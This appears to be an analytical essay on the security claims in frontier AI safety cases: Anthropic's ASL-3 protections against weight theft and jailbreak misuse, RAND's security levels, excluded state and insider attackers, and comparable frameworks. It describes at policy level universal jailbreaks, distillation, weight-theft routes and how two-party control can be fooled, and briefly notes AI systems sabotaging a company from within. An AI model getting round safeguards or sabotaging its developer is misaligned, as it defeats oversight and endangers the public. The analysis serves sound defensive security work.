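# Security claims in frontier AI safety cases: protecting model weights and preventing misuse

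## What the two security claims say and why they depend on each other

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish documents arguing that their models are safe enough to release. Much of that argument depends on two security claims. The first is that attackers will find it hard to steal the model. The second is that people who use the model through the company's own products will find it hard to get dangerous help from it, even if they keep trying. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed versions of both claims.

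A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. A thief would take them as a file, which for a frontier model can fill terabytes of storage. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out that the weights are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model, including computing power, training data and improvements in method. RAND cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training and, by RAND's estimate, can run a stolen copy with computing power costing less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but many employees know it and it may be possible to work it out from the weights.

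### Safety cases, sketches and determinations

Developers who make these claims borrow the idea of a safety case from operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The claim is what the developer wants the reader to accept, for example that a chatbot will not bring someone with an undergraduate science degree significantly closer to a biological weapon. The evidence might be records of experts trying and failing to get such help. The argument explains why the experts' failure is a good guide to what real attackers could do. The context states the conditions under which the claim is meant to hold, such as this version of the model, used through the company's app, with its filters on. The safety case applies only under those conditions, so it does not cover a thief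 who runs a copy of the weights at home.

Researchers often publish a safety case sketch, a worked or partial example of how the argument would go. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published one about misuse. No product launch depends on a sketch, so researchers can spell out every step and use assumptions where evidence is missing. A determination is a developer's formal decision that a real model needs, or meets, a given level of protection. Examples include Anthropic's documents on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger protections it activated in May 2025. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, cites "safety case methodologies" as an inspiration for how it has judged safeguards since October 2024.

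But a published determination gives outsiders less to check than a good sketch does. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) omits the specific weapons scenarios the company had prioritised, to avoid encouraging attempts.

### The claims in Anthropic's words

Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic must show that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, staff without access to systems that process weights, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The claim excludes state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic and insiders who have or can request access to the weights, so it could be true even if a leading intelligence agency targeted Anthropic and stole the model.

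Under the companion deployment standard, the company must show that it is "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". That capability is significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic's real-time filters covered only biological weapons.

"Robust" also has a specific meaning, and one leaked answer does not refute a claim of robustness. The standard calls for red teaming, which means hiring or inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's testers have to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to *consistently* extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other tools they could use.

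People in the field use "uplift" to mean how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a given harm, compared with the other tools available. Definitions differ in their baseline. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) compares harm done with AI to harm done without it. The ASL-3 standard instead compares it to harm done with whatever else the attacker could use, which can include a rival company's model. Under the ASL-3 definition, a model's uplift can shrink as the alternatives improve, even if the model itself doesn't change.

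Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who wants an answer anyway needs a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a harmful domain, whereas an ordinary one might work on a single question. In its written argument for the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic singles out "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which give detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in the domain.

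The focus reflects the company's view that a would-be attacker needs repeated help over a long period, because its biosecurity advisers described weapons projects as slow and prone to failure. The claim doesn't cover a single fact that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

Anthropic's main defence is the classifier guard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs in real time and blocks harmful ones. To build its guards, the company wrote down which uses it prohibits, which are borderline and which are plainly fine, then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models on them.

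### How the misuse claim rests on the theft claim

Classifier guards and the systems that watch for suspicious accounts run alongside the model on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, so a copy of the weights does not include them. The model's trained tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train it away. In a footnote to the deployment standard, Anthropic conceded that if it released a model's weights, the red-team tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass.

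An attacker who wants sustained, unguarded help from a particular model has two ways to get it. For any such attacker,

P(unguarded help) ≤ P(lasting jailbreak) + P(access to a stolen copy).

In a hypothetical case, if better classifier guards cut the first term from 5% to 0.1% while the second stays at 2%, the ceiling falls from 7% to 2.1%, and no further work on the guards will bring it below 2%. Red-team results on the guards are evidence only about the first term. A developer who concludes from them that its model gives would-be weapon makers no significant uplift is also assuming the theft claim, which covers the second term.

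When Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, it said that compromised weights could let people use its models without deployment protections. Its longer report adds that a stolen copy would allow the repeated exchanges at the centre of its threat model. Anthropic's current policy merges the two claims into one. Under this policy, a developer whose model crosses the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

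How much a safety case depends on preventing theft is open to dispute. In a May 2025 changelog entry that narrowed the insider part of the theft claim, Anthropic argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this. That seems right if the thief keeps the copy private, but it is much less convincing if the thief posts the file online. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a then-leading model, and possibly a second. Anthropic expects to reinforce its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks, but nobody can patch a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Theft may well be the less likely route, but comparing only likelihoods ignores that the damage from theft is permanent.

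The claim about theft also depends on the claim about misuse. RAND's catalogue of ways to steal a model includes extraction, in which the attacker reconstructs weights from the model's responses, and distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on those responses. Both use ordinary access to the product, so weak controls on customers weaken the theft claim. But strong controls may also increase the incentive to steal weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, Anthropic expects that incentive to grow as it closes other routes. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make unguarded use through the product harder, so theft becomes more attractive by comparison.

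### RAND's attacker tiers and security levels

A claim that model weights are hard to steal means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to develop a scale for such claims. It sorted attacking operations into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the tier below. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the tier that each should stop.

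| Attacker tier | Typical operations | Security level | One measure RAND lists at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | SL1 | A log of who has accessed sensitive assets |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
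| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the highest level in the table. It wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of the matching tier of attacks, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attacks in its tier. It added that no organisation could reach SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

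The levels draw on a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee, planting a candidate in the hiring process, and military takeover. RAND and its experts scored how feasible each vector was for each tier of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated eight as probably infeasible for the bottom three tiers but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only against criminals may never have considered them. The scores apply to a single operation against an average technology company, and repeated attempts raise the odds of success.

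An attacker needs only one of the vectors to succeed, so a company with excellent network defences can still lose the model if it has forgotten a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine.

This makes a security level awkward to use as evidence. The level is defined by an outcome (these attackers fail), but its benchmark is a list of measures that experts judged to be the minimum. RAND did not present the benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop all attackers, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Anthropic's list of in-scope attackers resembles RAND's third tier without the best-placed insiders, so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3. RAND (2026) has since extended the framework to assets other than weights.

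### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 Risk Reports

When RAND published its levels, Anthropic already had a scaling policy, dating from September 2023, that tied stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. RAND criticized such policies for not yet having concrete security plans, and offered its benchmarks as a rough blueprint. Anthropic took a somewhat different approach in its October 2024 revision, which redefined ASL-3 as outcomes to demonstrate and gave less detail about which controls to install.

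Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be safely below the threshold for weapons assistance. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, so it claimed that its safeguards met that standard without having established that the model required it. It wanted the protections ready before a model needed them, and it expected to need practice, writing that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". It kept open the option of returning to the weaker ASL-2 protections, and it determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

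Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, because Anthropic says it cannot follow the recommendations unilaterally. For models past the lower chemical and biological threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but does not guarantee that it will. The matching industry recommendation is less demanding about theft. It suggests precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights", which is close to how Anthropic had described the weaker ASL-2 security a year earlier. Security near RAND's SL4 appears only at higher thresholds.

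The same version introduced Risk Reports, public assessments that cover the company's models together and appear every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), places Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It lists classifier guards and controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

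The August report appears to still use the ASL terms. According to ai.rud.is, the report's appendix on weight security sets out which attackers the ASL-3 protections cover. That would fit version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. In that version, Anthropic uses the levels to name protections it already runs, but no longer to specify what a more capable future model would require.

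## State-backed attackers left outside the weight-protection claim

Anthropic's theft claim covers untargeted attacks by states, but Anthropic excluded any state-sponsored programme that specifically targets it, for instance by turning an employee or building a novel attack chain (a new series of exploits that leads to the target). It also excluded about ten non-state actors that have a state's resources or backing and can build such chains from zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about.

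The claim covers an attack in which a military hacking unit sends the same phishing email to ten thousand companies, including Anthropic. If an Anthropic engineer opens the email, and the unit notices and starts tailoring its next steps to Anthropic's systems, the claim no longer covers the rest of the operation. The attacker decides when to start tailoring, and will probably do so once it learns whose laptop it has reached, so the claim covers little more than the first steps of a state-backed attack.

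Anthropic has also described the exclusion in slightly different ways. The body of its May 2025 report lists "nation-state attackers" as out of scope without qualification. The February 2026 Risk Report repeats the narrower exclusion in one appendix, but the next appendix says the protections are scoped against "non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders". The difference matters little for phishing, since the controls that stop a criminal's email also stop a state's. The narrower exclusion is the better one for holding Anthropic to its claim, because it commits the company to protecting against more attackers.

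The exclusion covers all of OC5, the top tier on RAND's scale, and most or all of OC4. Anthropic's claim therefore leaves out even attackers well below the level at which RAND's experts doubted that any defence would work.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes even Anthropic's claim to be highly protected against all the attackers it lists as in scope, which include corporate espionage teams.

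### "Not needed" and "not achieved"

In May 2025, Anthropic left state-backed attackers out of its weight-protection claim because, it said, further testing "should confirm" that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". On this view, a government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps people with undergraduate science degrees. In February 2026, the company gave a different reason, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers requires security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

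Anthropic's May 2025 reason for excluding state-backed attackers was that the model would add little to their abilities. That is reassuring if true, and it can be tested by measuring how much the model adds. The February 2026 reason is that Anthropic cannot yet defend against these attackers. This implies that they could probably steal the weights, and it would hold even if the theft would be a disaster.

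Anthropic never formally withdrew the earlier reason. In the same Risk Report, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in producing novel chemical and biological weapons, and rated that risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". It also did not think its defences were complete in May 2025, when it wrote that it might eventually have to confine weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. Anthropic probably believed both things all along, and "not needed" has become harder to assert as its models have improved.

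"Not needed" was a reasonable position on chemical and biological weapons in 2025, and may still be, but it is much weaker for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated, end-to-end exploits on its own. Anthropic limited its release to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A leading intelligence agency already employs people who write exploits, but it would almost certainly want the equivalent of a few thousand more. Anthropic wrote in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* that AI lets adversaries operate faster and more broadly "with fewer resources".

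The tests that "should confirm" the exclusion might never have picked this up, because Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 threshold around weapons of mass destruction. As ai.rud.is points out, offensive hacking is still not one of the four threat models in the company's policy and has no threshold there.

Automated research also counts against the "not needed" argument. One of the four threat models in Anthropic's February report is AI that rapidly accelerates research and development, which could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". A state that stole such a model would gain that kind of power. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could erase what might be years of technological advantage and make race dynamics worse. In February, Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating this kind of work. By August, according to ai.rud.is,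 it still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

The count of about ten non-state groups also looks dated. A group counts if it has state-level resources or backing and can build novel attack chains from zero-days. Anthropic wrote the figure before any model could build end-to-end exploits unaided, and repeated it in February 2026. Since then Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, has released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues also credit with strong abilities to build such exploits. Their simulated attackers got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. Building an exploit is only part of running an operation against a well-defended company, so the number of capable groups has not necessarily risen sharply.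 But a fixed count is a poor way to describe this category now that software can supply the exploit-building skill that helps define it.

"Not achieved" is easier to believe than "not needed", but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, because a missing defence doesn't reduce the danger. To justify deployment, a developer needs another premise, such as that the harm would be small, which repeats the "not needed" claim, or that the benefits outweigh the risk. Anthropic argues that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test.

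The developer might instead argue that a state could steal a similar model from another company. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic separates the marginal risk that its own systems add from the absolute risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. If all frontier developers are vulnerable to state theft, one more vulnerable company adds little marginal risk, but the absolute risk is no lower. This argument is also weakest for the company with the best model, because no rival has an equivalent to steal.

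A company can also delay a release until it has the defences it needs. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed a release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with "safety and security progress by January". Six weeks is long enough to improve some safeguards, but defences against a leading state take years to build, and a developer that waited for them would fall far behind its competitors.

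### When a state steals the weights and they spread

"Not needed" also assumes that the state keeps what it steals. The harm from a state theft has two parts:

added harm = P(theft) × [harm by the state + P(spread) × harm by everyone who then gets a copy]

The reason given in May 2025 covers only the state's own use of stolen weights, which it treats as adding almost no risk. It leaves out the risk from others who might get a copy, including the people ASL-3 is meant to stop.

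A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would reveal the operation and give rivals the same advantage. Frontier models also need data-centre hardware, so most people could not run a copy themselves, although a single host with enough hardware could serve many users. But the model could still spread, because governments arm proxies and share with allies, their employees leak, and other governments hack them. Hacking tools offer a precedent. In April 2017 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and about a month later the WannaCry ransomware was using one of them to lock hospital computers in Britain.

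Even a small chance that a state would lose control of stolen weights can matter. As a made-up example, say criminals have a 1% chance of stealing the weights and would always post them online, while a leading state has a 10% chance of stealing them and would lose control of them one time in ten. Each then contributes a 1% chance that the weights become public. If Anthropic improves its ASL-3 controls and cuts the criminals' chance to 0.1% without slowing the state down, the state accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk. So as Anthropic gets better at stopping the attackers its claim covers, the attackers it leaves out account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

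Leaked weights do less damage if they spread when similarly capable models are already available, at least for hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five months before Fasano and colleagues published their assessment of GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. A leaked copy of Mythos Preview would have added a lot to criminals' abilities in spring 2026 and much less by the autumn. This offers little reassurance about newer models, or about biology, which Fasano and colleagues did not test.

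### Why Anthropic expects theft to get harder to prevent

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in the August 2026 Risk Report that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the standard of stopping sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with novel zero-day chains. Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' networks, so the statement is weaker evidence about them than about Anthropic. But it is consistent with RAND's finding that no organisation could reach SL5 in 2024, and Anthropic's admission about itself deserves some weight because it goes against the company's own interest.

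Anthropic also expects the problem to grow. It is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies in maturity, and every new site gives attackers another target. This trend seems the hardest to reverse, because demand for computing drives it and each extra site helps the business.

It also expects models to improve faster than defences, so that it will face attackers too sophisticated to stop reliably. This is less certain, because defenders use the same models. Anthropic's Glasswing project, which gives trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, found thousands of flaws before attackers had comparable tools. But defenders still have to patch every flaw that matters, because attackers need only a few unpatched ones.

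Anthropic's remaining worry is that the incentive to steal model weights grows as it closes easier ways of getting unguarded help. Open models such as GLM-5.3 reduce that incentive for attackers who would accept a slightly weaker model, since they can download one instead, but not for a state that wants the best model available.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically". This goal does not extend the ASL-3 claim to any new attacker.

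### The levels Google DeepMind and OpenAI name

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the counterparts to Anthropic's scaling policy. Both companies revise their frameworks, so the table gives the version and date of each.

| Framework | What the model can do | Security the developer names |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | About RAND SL2 |
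| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Substantially accelerate AI development | About RAND SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Fully automate the work of AI research teams | About RAND SL4 |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" standard, with no RAND level attached |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Reach "Critical" capability in any of these | Not yet specified; OpenAI would halt further development until it is |

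For models that could help with weapons, Google DeepMind names a lower security level than Anthropic claims. SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers making a moderate effort, while ASL-3 is meant to stop organised criminals and corporate spies. This difference is weak evidence of which company's weights are harder to steal, because a framework sets a minimum and Google DeepMind may well exceed it. One advantage of Google DeepMind's wording is that outsiders can look up the attacker tier behind each level. OpenAI's "High" standard specifies no such tier, so its claim is harder to compare with the other two.

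None of the three companies specifies SL5 for any capability. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for security near SL4 only at its higher thresholds, and Google DeepMind reserves that level for fully automated research. On paper, both companies accept that a leading state might steal a model that gives real help with weapons, and they ask for stronger security only when the model can do the work of AI researchers.

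### What stopping a leading state would take

In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to work out how a company might reach SL5, which RAND thought would probably take government help. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, among others, but caution that being thanked does not imply endorsement.

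They plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. These people spend years on it, with a budget of up to $1 billion and infrastructure and access that their government has built up over decades.

The draft puts all model development on an air-gapped network to defend against that attacker. On that network, the developer keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The limit should hold even after every other defence has failed. At one megabyte per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out. An attacker working over several years can wait that long, so the limit also has to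 be low enough to give defenders time to notice the copying.

Connections between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The buildings follow the rules US intelligence agencies use for secure rooms, including shielding against radio emissions that could reveal what a computer is doing. Staff go through five levels of vetting, and only people at the top level may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and always in pairs.

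Some of the necessary equipment does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer or has physical access to the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. New hardware features take years to develop, so the draft concentrates on work that companies must start early. *AI Security Priorities* also argues for hardware that protects weights, and calls defending them against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

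Following the draft would also change how a company works. Thiergart and colleagues concede that it might make training one model across several distant sites infeasible, and Anthropic is spreading its computing over more sites and providers. They designed the network for development, training and internal use. Keeping a model on an air-gapped network seems incompatible with selling access to it over the internet, so a product like Claude would probably need a weaker arrangement.

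They say they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, and whether long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state at all. Their document is version 0.1, and nobody has yet tested its design against the kind of attacker it is meant to stop.

Even the Task Force does not ask companies to run at SL5 today. It wants a frontier developer to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It mainly has in mind a company close to fully automating its AI research, when the most valuable work happens inside the company and a rival state has the most to gain from theft or sabotage. That focus is sensible, but the timing is worrying. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues themselves cited OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Amodei's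 view that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its successor. If Amodei is right, the model most worth stealing could exist a year or more before anyone can protect it from a leading state.

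## Which insiders the weight-protection claim covers

An employee who decides to steal model weights is already inside many of the defences that an outside hacker would have to break. Anthropic's claim to protect its weights from theft covers some of these employees, but it has covered fewer since 14 May 2025, when the company issued version 2.2 of its scaling policy with a rewritten footnote about insiders. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

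In version 2.1, then six weeks old, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". To fall outside the claim, an employee had to be both highly sophisticated and under a state's control. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk" only, and excluded all sophisticated insiders along with anyone a state has compromised. It defined the two kinds of insider by their access:

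- A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights".
- A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems.

Here, an insider counts as "sophisticated" because of the access their job allows, not their skill. An engineer who has never hacked anything qualifies if she can request access to the right servers, while a talented hacker who works in recruitment is a basic insider. The main text of the policy still listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and the exclusion of the employees best placed to take the weights was only in a footnote.

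The claim would cover a recruiter who has a company laptop but no access to any machine that handles weights, if he tried to break into those machines. It would not cover a research engineer who can request a few hours on a training cluster when something goes wrong, or an administrator with standing access to the servers that run Claude. Both are excluded even if they act alone, with little skill and no foreign backing, though the version 2.1 wording would probably have covered them.

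On days when the engineer has made no request, she fits both categories. She is a basic insider because she lacks access and a sophisticated one because she can request it. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude her from the claim. One appendix of the February 2026 Risk Report describes the excluded insiders only as people with "persistent access", but a footnote on the next page adds those who can request it.

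### What a second person's approval can stop

Anthropic does run controls against the employees it leaves out of the claim. The most important, described in its ASL-3 report, is two-party control. An employee who needs the weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request in real time. The permission then expires automatically.

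Requiring a colleague's approval and logging access under the engineer's name makes theft harder for a dishonest engineer acting alone, because she can no longer copy the weights without anyone knowing she had access. But she can lie about why she needs access, and a plausible lie will look like the requests her colleagues approve every week.

Anthropic has some evidence about how people handle this kind of task. Its employees often have to approve commands before its coding tool runs them. In February 2026, the company reported that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never see a malicious one. Approving a colleague's request for weights is rarer and more serious, so people may take more care over it, but they will still almost never see a request from a thief.

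As a made-up example, suppose 200 employees can request access, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 2%. If approvers detect 70% of false reasons, the chance that a lone thief gets access falls to about 0.6%. The chance that any two of the 200 are dishonest in the same year is only about 0.02%, so a lone thief fooling an approver is about 30 times as likely as there being two dishonest employees who could collude.

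The last figure depends on employees turning dishonest independently of each other, which is optimistic. A thief can recruit a friend, and a criminal group that can afford to bribe one engineer can probably afford to bribe two. The control does very little against two people who collude, because one can approve the other's request and the exchange will look routine in the log. Assigning approvers at random would make this harder. Anthropic does not specify in its public descriptions who chooses the approver, and it redacted part of the February description on public safety grounds.

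An administrator who maintains the approval software may not need an accomplice, because she might be able to grant herself access without making a request, or turn off the log. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring extra reviews for some changes to the code behind its security systems, along with cryptographic signatures that show who made each change. In May 2025, however, it still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work in progress. An exception or bypass in the approval system could let an administrator get access without a second person's approval.

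Limits on how fast data can leave the secure environment help here because they apply to approved and unapproved users alike. A thief with valid access still has to transfer terabytes of data. Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" in May 2025 and expected them to become tight enough "over time". The administrator must also be unable to raise them.

### The dispute over the amendment

Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" on its policy updates page and explained it in a changelog. For weapons, it argued that jailbreaks are more likely than theft to spread an unguarded model, and that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal one does not significantly affect the risk. Its policy treated models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher as a separate danger. For those models, Anthropic argued that the threat generally comes from AI systems sabotaging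 the company from within, which requires no theft.

The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because a hundred people who each need one colleague's approval could easily be a bigger threat than thousands of criminals who would first have to break in. Anthropic also did not say how many employees it had excluded, so the number may not be small.

That question came up again in November 2025, in the comments on *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. The post's author had expected "sophisticated insiders" to mean 50 to 100 people, but raised the estimate to 2,000 to 3,000 after hearing Anthropic's reading, which could include staff at cloud companies. An Anthropic employee disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. The employee had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights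 themselves, and was not sure, "even after asking around", why the policy referred to systems that process them.

The two readings differ greatly because many engineers might be able to log in to a server that runs Claude without having permission to open the weight files. Anthropic's written definition excludes these engineers from the claim, while its employee's reading would include them. If people inside the company were unsure which reading was right six months after the amendment, outsiders can't be expected to know how much protection Anthropic promised.

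Critics attacked the amendment as soon as Opus 4 launched. They were fairly sympathetic to the argument about weapons, since a model that helps amateurs is not an obvious target for a corrupt engineer, but they were much less willing to accept the argument about AI research. Anyone who stole a model that could do a junior researcher's work quickly and cheaply could use it to speed up their own AI development, perhaps with fewer precautions. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, and models near that threshold could be far more capable. The critics seem right about this, because Anthropic gave a good reason to worry about sabotage but no reason to worry less about theft.

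They also argued that the exclusion could undermine the claim about outsiders. Criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's defences would fail against a dishonest engineer, they may also fail against criminals who have hijacked an honest engineer's laptop. Two-party control and hardware keys reduce this risk, because the criminals would also need the engineer's physical key and would have to persuade a colleague to approve the request. The objection applies most strongly to administrators with standing access, because their accounts are the most useful to a thief.

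The exclusion also makes the claim harder for employees to check. Security-minded employees often judge their company's defences by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. Before the amendment, an engineer who found an easy way to do so had good evidence that Anthropic was breaking its policy, but the policy now permits that weakness.

Critics were suspicious mainly because Anthropic lowered a requirement days before it first had to meet it. They asked whether its defences had fallen short of the old wording. Anthropic may instead have met the old standard in a way that was too expensive to keep up, since the policy allowed temporary measures such as keeping weights on an isolated network. It also published the amendment with a marked-up comparison of the two versions. But companies rarely rewrite a requirement that they are comfortable meeting. The amendment is reasonable evidence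 that Anthropic doubted it could show compliance, but weak evidence that it was in breach, because "most insider risk" was too vague to test.

### Stronger protection as a recommendation

Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended much stronger insider protection for the whole industry. The recommendation in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies to developers whose models can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams. These developers should make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. The recommendation covers more than theft, because an insider could also misuse internal tools that are less restricted than the public product, or secretly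 modify a model.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed this recommendation and took it to mean that security must now protect against insider threats. That reading is too generous, because Anthropic does not mention insiders in its recommendations for models that help with chemical or biological weapons, the models its ASL-3 protections were built around. Anthropic also does not promise to follow any of its industry recommendations itself, including this one.

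At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans mainly to monitor insiders, a category in which it includes AI systems as well as humans. It intends to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying insider behaviour. According to thezvi's account of its roadmap, Anthropic aims to be "moving towards" this state by January 2027. Logs deter theft and help investigators afterwards, but they can't recover stolen weights. They would be more effective alongside limits on outgoing data tight enough to give a monitor time to react.

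Anthropic's own claim still excluded sophisticated insiders, including administrators with standing access. In February 2026 the company became more candid about the reason, saying that it had not achieved protection against them rather than that such protection was not needed. It made the same change for state-backed attackers.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code of Practice

Google DeepMind's framework covers insiders largely through the RAND security levels it names. For weapons-relevant models it asks for SL2, one level below the one meant to stop disgruntled employees, so as written it does not commit the company to stopping its own staff from stealing them. That commitment begins only at SL3, which the framework asks for on models that substantially accelerate AI development. Anthropic, by contrast, claims to protect its weapons-relevant models against employees without access.

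OpenAI says less than Anthropic about which insiders it means to stop. In documents that accompany its models, it describes an insider-risk programme, access controls and limits on outgoing data, but its "High" security standard does not specify which employees it covers. Critics could find the gap in Anthropic's claim because Anthropic had written it down, so OpenAI's omission makes its position harder to criticise without making it stronger.

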